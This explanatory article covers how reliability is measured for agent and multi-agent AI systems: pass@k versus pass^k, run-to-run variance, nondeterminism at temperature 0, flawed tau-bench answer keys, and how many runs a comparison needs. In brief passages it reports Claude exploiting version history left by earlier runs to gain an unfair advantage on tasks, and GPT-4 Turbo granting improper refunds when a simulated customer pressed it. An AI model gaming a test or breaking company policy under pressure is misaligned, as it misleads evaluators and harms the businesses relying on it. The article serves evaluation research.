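# Evaluating AI systems built from language-model sub-agents: what single runs hide and how reliability is measured

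## What a system of sub-agents is, and what a single score leaves out

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece, or token, at a time. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model outputs a request, such as a web search or a file edit, ordinary software carries it out, and the model continues with the result. Many AI products now combine several agents. One divides the job into parts, others do the parts, and the results are combined at the end. The performance of such a system is usually reported as a success rate, which is the share of test tasks it got right when it tried each one once. This rate doesn't show how consistently the system succeeds at a given task, because agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task.

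A sub-agent is a language model with its own instructions and tools that does one part of a larger system's task. For example, a user might ask a web research assistant whether the Chinese emperor Wu of Han or Julius Caesar was older, and by how many years. An orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns the work and combines the results, passes the question to a planner, which splits it into two lookups and a subtraction. A searcher runs web queries and reports the birth years, 156 BC for Wu and 100 BC for Caesar. A writer calculates the 56-year gap and drafts the reply. The planner, searcher and writer are the sub-agents in this system. The code around a model, which supplies its tools, prompts and working loop, is its scaffold.

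The question about the emperor comes from *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Baidu Search design with almost the same division of labour. Its orchestrator, the Master, sends easy questions straight to the Writer and uses the Planner only for hard ones. If a sub-task fails, the Master orders a new plan. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its research product along similar lines, with a lead agent directing search and citation sub-agents. This system beat a single-agent version by 90.2 percent in the company's internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

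Sub-agents usually pass on their conclusions without most of the material behind them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes each sub-agent as working in its own context window (the text a model can see at once) and returning a summary of its findings. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but critical details often disappear after several handoffs. If the searcher finds two sources that give different birth years and reports only one of them, the writer receives no sign of the conflict.

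### Scoring the whole and scoring a part

A task is one test with a defined input and a rule for success. A run is one attempt at it, and the trajectory is the full record of that attempt: model output, tool calls and tool results. A scorer then decides whether the run succeeded. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the words "trial" and "grader" for run and scorer.) If p₁ is the probability that one run of task 1 succeeds, p₂ the same for task 2, and so on up to task n, then

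pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Nobody observes these probabilities directly. Most papers run each task once and report the fraction that succeeded. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that this fraction can shift by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is picked.

A system's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from software projects, switching only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared three models in three frameworks (ready-made packages of scaffold code) on three benchmarks, and found that among models of similar ability, the choice of framework mattered as much as the choice of model. A complete system's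 score therefore does not isolate what the language model contributed, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out. For the same reason, it does not isolate what the searcher or the writer contributed.

Testing sub-agents separately can miss how they handle each other's mistakes. Suppose the developers of the research assistant give the writer correct notes, and it turns them into a good answer 95% of the time. In the live system, the notes come from the searcher, and some are wrong. If the dates in the notes are wrong, a writer that subtracts them perfectly will still give a wrong answer. A more careful writer might notice that the dates make no sense and ask for another search, but a test on correct notes can't measure that ability.

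Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' reports and found that improvements at one layer of a system often do not improve the final result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, likewise concludes that competence at sub-tasks does not consistently produce end-to-end reliability. Jarmak still recommends evaluating retrieval separately from generation, because otherwise nobody can tell which stage produced a wrong answer.

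*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) reports this problem in an eight-agent system that helps people formulate prompts. Each agent works from the previous one's output, and the developers say they cannot trace any outcome for the user to a particular agent. Their logs held evidence about three of the eight agents. They therefore limit their claims to the pipeline as a whole.

Many teams will want to test both the final result and the steps that led to it. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025), a report on the customer-service systems of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes checking whether a lead agent and its sub-agents solved the user's problem and whether they performed as expected at key points along the way. But Anthropic found that tests that require a particular sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers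 had not thought of.

### Where the variation comes from

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues write the score of a run as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. Each of these, as well as the software that manages the runs, can cause two runs of the same task to end differently.

The wording of the task is the easiest to overlook. "Who was older" probably means "who was born first", but a model could read it as "who lived longer", which gives a much smaller gap in years. If the searcher and writer use one reading in one run and the other in the next, the score changes even though their ability has not. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place. Wording does not always matter this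 much. *DSV-Mem* (2026) rewrote each of its benchmark's questions in three equivalent ways, and the accuracy of Gemini 3.7 Flash changed by less than one percentage point. But those rewrites kept the same meaning, so we can learn little from the result about questions that have two.

Sampling inside the model is a more familiar cause. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a chatbot, this may change the phrasing. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how an agent's output becomes an action, which brings back an observation that becomes part of the model's next input. If the searcher happens to leave "of Han" out of its query, it may get pages about Emperor Wu of Jin, who lived about four centuries later, and the rest of the work is then based on the wrong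 man.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, but setting it to zero does not make runs identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason and co-authors, reports a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs at that setting. The paper points to rounding in the arithmetic, parallel processing and the way servers batch requests.

Search tools can also return different results for the same query. *DR Tulu* (2025), which presents an open research agent, reports a test that sent 100 queries to Google twice. When a query was repeated almost immediately, the two top-ten lists shared 7.67 results on average. After a week they shared 6.01, and only 2.93 were at the same rank. Over about two months, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found a 45% overlap between the sets of links from ordinary search, and less for the AI search products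 it tested. An evaluator can remove this variation by recording the search results and replaying them. That makes runs easier to compare, but it doesn't test the assistant on the changing web it will search for its users.

*DR Tulu* also reports running a search agent twice on 300 questions that require combining facts. The final answers differed in 29.3% of cases. Because the agent searched during each run, that figure mixes the model's randomness with the search engine's.

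Rules for retries and timeouts determine what counts as a failure. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each query after 120 seconds and recorded timeouts as wrong answers, reasoning that a user would experience them that way. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, did something similar in an experiment comparing the companies that host models. It retried each question up to three times and then counted remaining errors as failures, which substantially lowered the scores of hosts that kept rejecting requests for exceeding a rate limit. For its public results, however, Epoch AI normally clears such errors before reporting a score. Either policy is defensible, depending on what the score is for. A buyer may well want outages to count, but someone deciding whether to rewrite the searcher's prompt would do better to list infrastructure failures (runs lost to a timeout, an outage or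 a broken test environment) separately.

Runs can also interfere with one another. Leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together, and Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history from earlier runs. Such problems are hard to spot in a pass rate, which is one reason the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly reads trajectories as well as counting successes.

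The scorer can also vary. A short program can check a birth year, but a research report has to be read and judged, often by another language model. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes grading the same 23 students' notebooks five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5 did so for 13.0%, and its totals for a single student differed by up to 5 points. The GPT-5 models in the study could not run below a temperature of 1, which probably explains much of the difference.

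For search agents, the scorer seems to add less variation than the agent does. *ModalSearcher* (2026) ran its agent five times and separately judged one fixed set of answers five times. Scores generally varied less across the repeated judgings than across the repeated runs. On the 300 questions from *DR Tulu*, judging the same trajectories twice gave 67.67 and 66.33. Scores vary more when the judge uses tools. In *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, overall scores barely changed when the judge ran again, but factuality scores changed by up to 3 points, probably because the factuality checker searches the web.

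When a verdict changes, the cause may be hard to identify. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of a model judge that compares chatbot answers, notes that an ambiguous item produces the same pattern of changing verdicts as an unstable judge.

Repeating an evaluation shows how much scores vary by chance and makes their average more precise, but it doesn't correct an error that affects every run alike. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the scorer rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold.

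### Two agents with the same score

Suppose the research assistant's developers are choosing between two search agents, and they have 100 lookup tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8. Both have a pass@1 of 80%.

If the orchestrator retries once whenever a lookup fails, B fails twice in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so its success rate rises to 96%. A stays at 80%, because its second attempt fails wherever its first did. This calculation assumes that B's attempts are independent and that the orchestrator can recognise a failed lookup. Without a way to check, the orchestrator only has two answers to choose from after a second attempt. If, instead of retrying, users need the same lookup to be right on five separate occasions, B succeeds all five times with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is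 about 33 of the 100 tasks. A still succeeds on 80.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two such agents look identical if accuracy is the only measure, even though one always fails the same tasks and the other's failures are random. A second run of the benchmark usually reveals the difference, since A repeats its results exactly, whereas B's outcome changes on about 32 of the 100 tasks. B's total score also varies, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so a single run might well put it at 76% or 84% and make it look worse or better than A.

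Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *RE-Searcher* (2025) ran search agents twice on the same questions and separated those an agent got right both times ("always right") from those it got right only once ("random right"). GPT-4o had few "random right" questions. Qwen2.5, which had no prior training in using tools, had about as many "random right" questions as "always right" ones, or more. For an agent like B, the two kinds would become equally common once its success probability fell to two thirds.

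The difference affects what the developers should do next. With A, they should find out what the 20 tasks it always fails have in common and send them to another tool or a person. With B, they should work on checking answers and trying again.

### What people want to know from a score

Someone choosing between two versions of the research assistant mainly wants to know which is better on average, and even finding that out takes more than one run. Jarmak describes one configuration of a coding agent that led another by 0.054, including a lead of 0.300 on one task. When she ran both three times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the two tied every time on that task.

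A user who depends on the assistant every day also cares whether a good result will repeat. A and B have the same average score but differ greatly in repeatability, and measuring that difference requires several runs of each task. For example, pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and the intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

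Neither an average nor a measure of repeatability shows how serious the failures are. The scorer marks a run as a failure if the assistant replies that it could not find Emperor Wu's birth year, and does the same if the assistant confidently gives the wrong year and an invented source, although only the wrong year is likely to end up in somebody's article. Rabanser and colleagues contrast harmless formatting errors with deleted files. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% can still have an excellent average.

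## Customer-service tasks repeated up to eight times: the tau-bench experiment

The measure pass^k comes from tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. A shop or an airline needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time. In *τ-Bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore ran each task several times and measured how often all the runs succeeded.

The original release has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, the agent talks with a customer played by a second language model, which is told what the customer wants. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent should refuse the change and offer instead to cancel the booking and make a new one. When the conversation ends, a program compares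 the database with the correct final state, which the benchmark's designers recorded in advance.

The simulated customer words things differently from run to run, so repeating a task tests both whether the agent reaches the right result across different conversations about the same problem and how much the agent's own output varies.

GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks. Its probability of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task was below 25%.

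### Two measures from the same runs

Suppose again that p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that one run of each task succeeds. If runs of the same task are independent, then

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the n tasks

pass^k = the average of pᵢᵏ over the n tasks.

The metrics pass@k and pass^k are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all, and pass^k falls towards the share that it solves every time.

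The names pass@k and pass^k differ by one character and are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives GPT-4o's retail results as 61% pass@1 and 25% "pass@8". Pass@8 counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so it can't be lower than pass@1. The 25% must be pass^8.

To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task m times and counts the successes, c. Then, for one task,

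estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. The one for pass@k, which comes from a 2021 paper on OpenAI's coding model Codex, subtracts the share that contain only failures. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

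Suppose an agent handles the same refund request eight times and gets it right five times. There are C(8, 3) = 56 possible groups of three runs. Ten contain only successes and one contains only failures, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10/56, or 18%, and the estimate of pass@3 is 55/56, or 98%. The single-attempt rate is 5/8, or 63%.

A simpler method is to raise 5/8 to the third power, which gives 24%. This is too high on average because it allows the same successful run to be drawn more than once. The formula with C(c, k) is right on average, but it is crude for a single task. When m and k are both 8, a task with seven successes scores zero, the same as a task with none. Running each task more than k times makes the estimate steadier.

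Each of the m attempts also has to be a separate run of the whole task. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Pass@k* that counting the tests inside a single run as attempts can give a broken program a high score. A program that passes four of its ten tests gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%.

### Why 61% does not become 2%

Pass^8 can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone, because it concerns eight runs of the same task and tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that has just solved a task is probably working on one of the easier ones, so it is more likely to succeed again. Multiplying the single-attempt rate by itself, 0.61⁸, gives about 2%, far below the figure that Yao and colleagues measured. That calculation would be correct if GPT-4o had the same 61% chance on every task. It also gives the chance that the agent gets through eight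 randomly chosen tasks without a mistake.

If GPT-4o had always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The general rule follows from the shape of the curve y = xᵏ. Write μ for the average of the pᵢ, which is pass@1. For k of 2 or more, the curve bends upwards between 0 and 1, so it never drops below its tangent at μ:

pᵢᵏ ≥ μᵏ + kμᵏ⁻¹(pᵢ − μ).

Now average both sides over the tasks. The differences pᵢ − μ average to zero, so the last term disappears and leaves

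pass^k ≥ (pass@1)ᵏ.

The two sides are equal only if every task has the same probability of success. Since pᵢᵏ is never larger than pᵢ, pass^k cannot exceed pass@1. A pass@1 of 61% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 2% to 61%.

For k = 2, pass^2 minus (pass@1)² is the between-task variance of the pᵢ, because it is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Pass@1 minus pass^2 is the within-task variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Agent A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, so all its variation is between tasks and its pass^2 is 80%. Agent B has an 80% chance on every task, so all its variation is within tasks and its pass^2 is 64%.

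With a larger k, a gap still shows that some tasks are harder for the agent than others, but not how the difficulty is distributed. An agent that always solves a quarter of the tasks and has a 48% chance on each of the others would score about 61% on one attempt and 25% on all eight. So would an agent with a 92% chance on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. A company could fully rely on the first agent for a quarter of its requests, but it couldn't fully rely on the second for any. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to look at the number of successes on each task.

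### Wrong answer keys

A task can also look hard or erratic because its answer key is wrong. In *SABER*, a study done for Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every retail and airline task in tau-bench. The answer key for one airline task requires the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate. But the policy allows compensation for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer doesn't want to do either. An agent can therefore pass only by breaking the policy.

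In other tasks, the instructions fit more than one outcome. One customer has to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the scorer accepts only one. An agent that picked a card at random would pass half of its runs but would pass all eight only 0.4% of the time. It would look seriously unreliable on pass^8, although both choices fit the customer's words. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. They estimate that errors in the data limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

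Reviewers don't fully agree on which airline tasks are faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that Amazon's reviewers flagged 24 tasks and that they themselves flagged 25, with 20 in common. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks also gives 24 as the number of faulty tasks, and links to a version with only the other 26.

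When Kirgis and colleagues dropped their 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the agents almost never passed them consistently. The size of the rise may partly reflect how the reviewers searched, because they began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed. They checked each one by hand, but a search that starts from failures is more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

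Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of dropping them, and the models' ranking changed. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 averaged 45.3% over three runs, behind Qwen3-Thinking at 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3%. On the repaired tasks, GPT-5 led with 78.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking at 58.5%. With only 50 tasks, chance could easily explain the original differences between models, but GPT-5's gain of more than 33 points is too large to explain that easily. Some of the gain probably comes from the repaired version's fuller instructions to the simulated customers.

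Cuadron and colleagues say the errors persisted in the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, a 2025 successor. Its new telecom tasks seem much cleaner. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of 168 benchmarks, reports no major problems and five minor ones in 114 tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated.

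Writing such tasks is still error-prone. Before the release of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, reviewers read all 580 tasks and found 101 that needed correction. A person with the same kind of tools also completed a selection of the tasks that every model had failed in every run. This check is useful for anyone reporting pass^k, because a task that no model passes may be very hard or may be broken.

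### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

The most extensive recent results come from Thinkingbox, a test environment built by researchers at Microsoft and several universities. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to software. As in tau-bench, the agent talks with a simulated user and follows a written policy, and a program checks the final state of the database. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message. The researchers left out requests with several defensible outcomes, which should prevent problems like the one with the two credit cards.

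The table shows how often six of the models succeeded on a single attempt, and how many tasks each passed in all, some or none of the 20 runs.

| Model | pass@1 | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some runs | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
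| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are practically tied on single attempts, but they differ in consistency, as agents A and B do. Opus 5 either passes every run or fails every run on most tasks, while GPT-5.4 has mixed results on about two thirds of them. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single attempts but second by the number of tasks it passes on every run.

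The published pass^20 figures are harder to compare because the paper uses two calculations. GPT-5.4 passed 128 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, or 25.25%, which matches the unbiased formula when m and k are both 20. The paper's table lists 30.62% because it averages (c/20)²⁰ over the tasks, where c is the number of successful runs for each task, so a task with 19 successes counts as 0.36 of a task.

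Li and colleagues chose this method because the unbiased estimate is zero on so many hard tasks that it barely separates the weaker models. But their method gives a pass^20 of 0.72% to Grok-4.3, which never passed any task 20 times out of 20. The 47.53% reported for Opus 5 equals the strict count, 241 out of 507, so comparing it with GPT-5.4's 30.62% makes the gap look too small. By the strict count, Opus 5 scores 47.5% and GPT-5.4 scores 25.2%.

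Rare faults outside the agent also matter more when all 20 runs have to succeed. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, and these ended 63 of the 9,157 conversations in a sample they examined. If system errors occurred randomly at that rate in every run, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on about 87% of tasks.

The simulated user can also spoil a run. Two language models checked its follow-up messages and flagged 6.3% of them for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The flagged share was 10.4% in GPT-5.4's conversations and 1.7% in Opus 5's, so some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may come from the simulated user.

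### When every run has to succeed, and when one is enough

Pass^k suits an agent that does the same job repeatedly without anyone checking each result. If it processes the same type of refund every night and a manager reviews the results once a week, pass^7 is a natural measure. The right k depends on the job, and a pass^8 from one benchmark can't be compared with a pass^20 from another.

Some decisions require only pass@1. For example, a company can estimate how many of next month's 1,000 requests will go wrong by multiplying 1,000 by the failure rate, provided that the requests resemble the test tasks. Repeated runs add information about how those failures will be distributed across the requests.

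Agents with the same pass^k can also differ in how costly their failures are. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Pass@k is the better measure when a task is easy to retry and a dependable check can identify a successful attempt. For example, a programmer with thorough tests can let an agent try ten times and keep a version that passes.

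Business tasks rarely offer such a check. GPT-5.4 solved 91% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 runs, but a company could benefit from that only if it could recognise the successful run. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, so nothing obvious marked the run as a failure. In 43%, the database contained an extra change that should not have been there. Thinkingbox resets the database before every attempt, but a real company would have to find and undo the unwanted change before trying again.

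Another approach is to check each change before the agent makes it. Cuadron and colleagues had agents remind themselves of the policy and ask the customer to confirm before changing the database. On the repaired airline tasks, this raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2%. On the repaired retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell slightly, from 82.3% to 81.0%. Real customers may catch fewer mistakes than these tests suggest, because the simulated customer works from a written description of what the customer wants and reads every confirmation message.

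## Ten complete runs of a coding benchmark: how far one score can stray

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much an agent's score changes when it repeats a whole benchmark. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Ten runs of each of the twelve combinations produced 60,000 trajectories.

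In each task, the agent receives a request from a real software project, such as a bug report, and edits the code. Automated tests check whether the change works. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training in coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. Anyone can download all three. One scaffold, nano-agent, is a minimal program that the researchers wrote. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model.

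The table shows the average score over ten runs, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs. The "usual" temperature is the one recommended for each model.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
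| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. It was widest for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, which solved 60.6% of the tasks in its worst run and 66.6% in its best. At their usual temperatures, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, and DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent from 28.8% to 32.4%.

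These gaps partly reflect the number of runs. Ten draws from a bell curve span about three standard deviations on average, but three draws span only about 1.7. An evaluator who makes three runs will tend to see a smaller gap, even if the agent is no steadier. The standard deviation is a better measure to use across experiments.

The median standard deviation in this experiment was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent would differ in score by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. A developer who changed a prompt between the two runs could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the new prompt.

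The size of the standard deviation follows from how the agent does on individual tasks. If the tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, the variance of one run's score is the within-task variance divided by the number of tasks, N:

s² = [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / N.

Tasks that the agent solves half the time contribute most to this variance, while tasks that it always solves or always fails contribute nothing. With the same mix of difficulty but 100 tasks instead of 500, s would be about 2.2 times as large.

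### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

The scores were no steadier at temperature 0, even though the model then always takes the most probable token. The standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and none was lower than the same agent's at its usual temperature. Four of the six were higher, but that may be chance, because ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value.

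The explanation starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept only three significant digits and added 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it would round 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and get 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round it to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones, and a language model calculates its probabilities from very long sums.

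According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order changes mainly because servers process several users' requests in a batch. The software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. The company, an AI developer, asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test, an improved version of it took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

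Such small differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The paper tested models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of batch size, type of GPU (the chip that does the arithmetic) and number of GPUs. For one small reasoning model using a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve was about 9 points on the 30 problems of a mathematics contest and about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Calculating with 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation.

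Yuan and colleagues also blame parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disagrees, because the operations a model uses to generate text are normally written so that this order doesn't affect the result. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer each time. Both agree that batch size matters, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still reports that a prompt can produce different tokens when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch.

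Runs can also differ because of the agent's tools. A test command may print how many seconds it took, or a slow command may finish in one run and reach a time limit in the next. Either changes the model's next input, even if the model's arithmetic is repeatable. Bjarnason and co-authors mention timing as a possible cause but do not separate it from the other causes.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 hardly changed, though its usual temperature was already 0.2. Jarmak therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because if the deployed agent will run at another temperature, the evaluation measures a different agent.

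### Two runs that part at token 94

One of the 500 tasks is to make a small addition to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits long lists into pages, and the agent has to add a method that lets programmers loop over those pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted this task in nano-agent at temperature 0, and two of its runs began with the same 93 tokens.

At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file. The first run failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second checked the surrounding code more carefully, put the method in the right place and passed.

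The example doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 determined the outcome. The failed run made its fatal mistake later, and the two runs could have diverged in many other ways before then. To test whether the wording mattered, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version and compare the success rates.

Most pairs of runs diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median point at which two runs first differed was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 and token 32. Temperature 0 delays the split only slightly relative to the length of a whole trajectory. Bjarnason and co-authors expect longer tasks to vary more, since a difference has more time to grow, but they tested only one benchmark.

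Runs that diverge early still usually end with the same result. Pass@5 and pass^5 together give the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. It therefore passed all five attempts on 15.5% of tasks, failed all five on 47.1%, and had mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 63.5% on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so about 27% of tasks had mixed results.

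The paper describes its 24.9-point gap in two ways. The introduction calls it the largest gap between pass@k (the best case) and pass^k (the worst case). The results section calls it the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5, which belongs to Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Only the second description fits the other numbers, because DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart.

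### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging over several runs reduces the noise. If two agents each get n runs, and a single run's score has standard deviation s for both, each agent's average score has variance s²/n. The difference between the two averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is s√(2/n).

Under the usual 5% test, an evaluator treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real difference to clear that bar 80% of the time, its true size has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it:

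d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²s² / d².

With a standard deviation between runs (s) of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On a 500-task benchmark, that is 9,000 trajectories for the first comparison and 36,000 for the second. Even then, the evaluator will miss a real difference of that size one time in five. Reducing the miss rate to one in twenty would take 15 runs per agent for a 2-point difference.

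Large differences are much cheaper to find. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, and no plausible amount of rerun noise could reverse a gap of almost 29 points. One run in each scaffold would have been enough to show that nano-agent did better. (It would not have shown why. R2E-Gym allowed only 100 tool calls per task and nano-agent allowed 500, which may explain part of the gap.)

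The formula assumes that the evaluator already knows s, so the smallest run counts it gives are too low. For a difference of 5 points, it gives two runs of each agent. But if the evaluator has to estimate s from those four runs, the observed difference must exceed 4.30 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. A true difference of 5 points is only 3.3 standard errors, so the test would usually miss it. With only one run of each agent, the evaluator can't estimate s at all.

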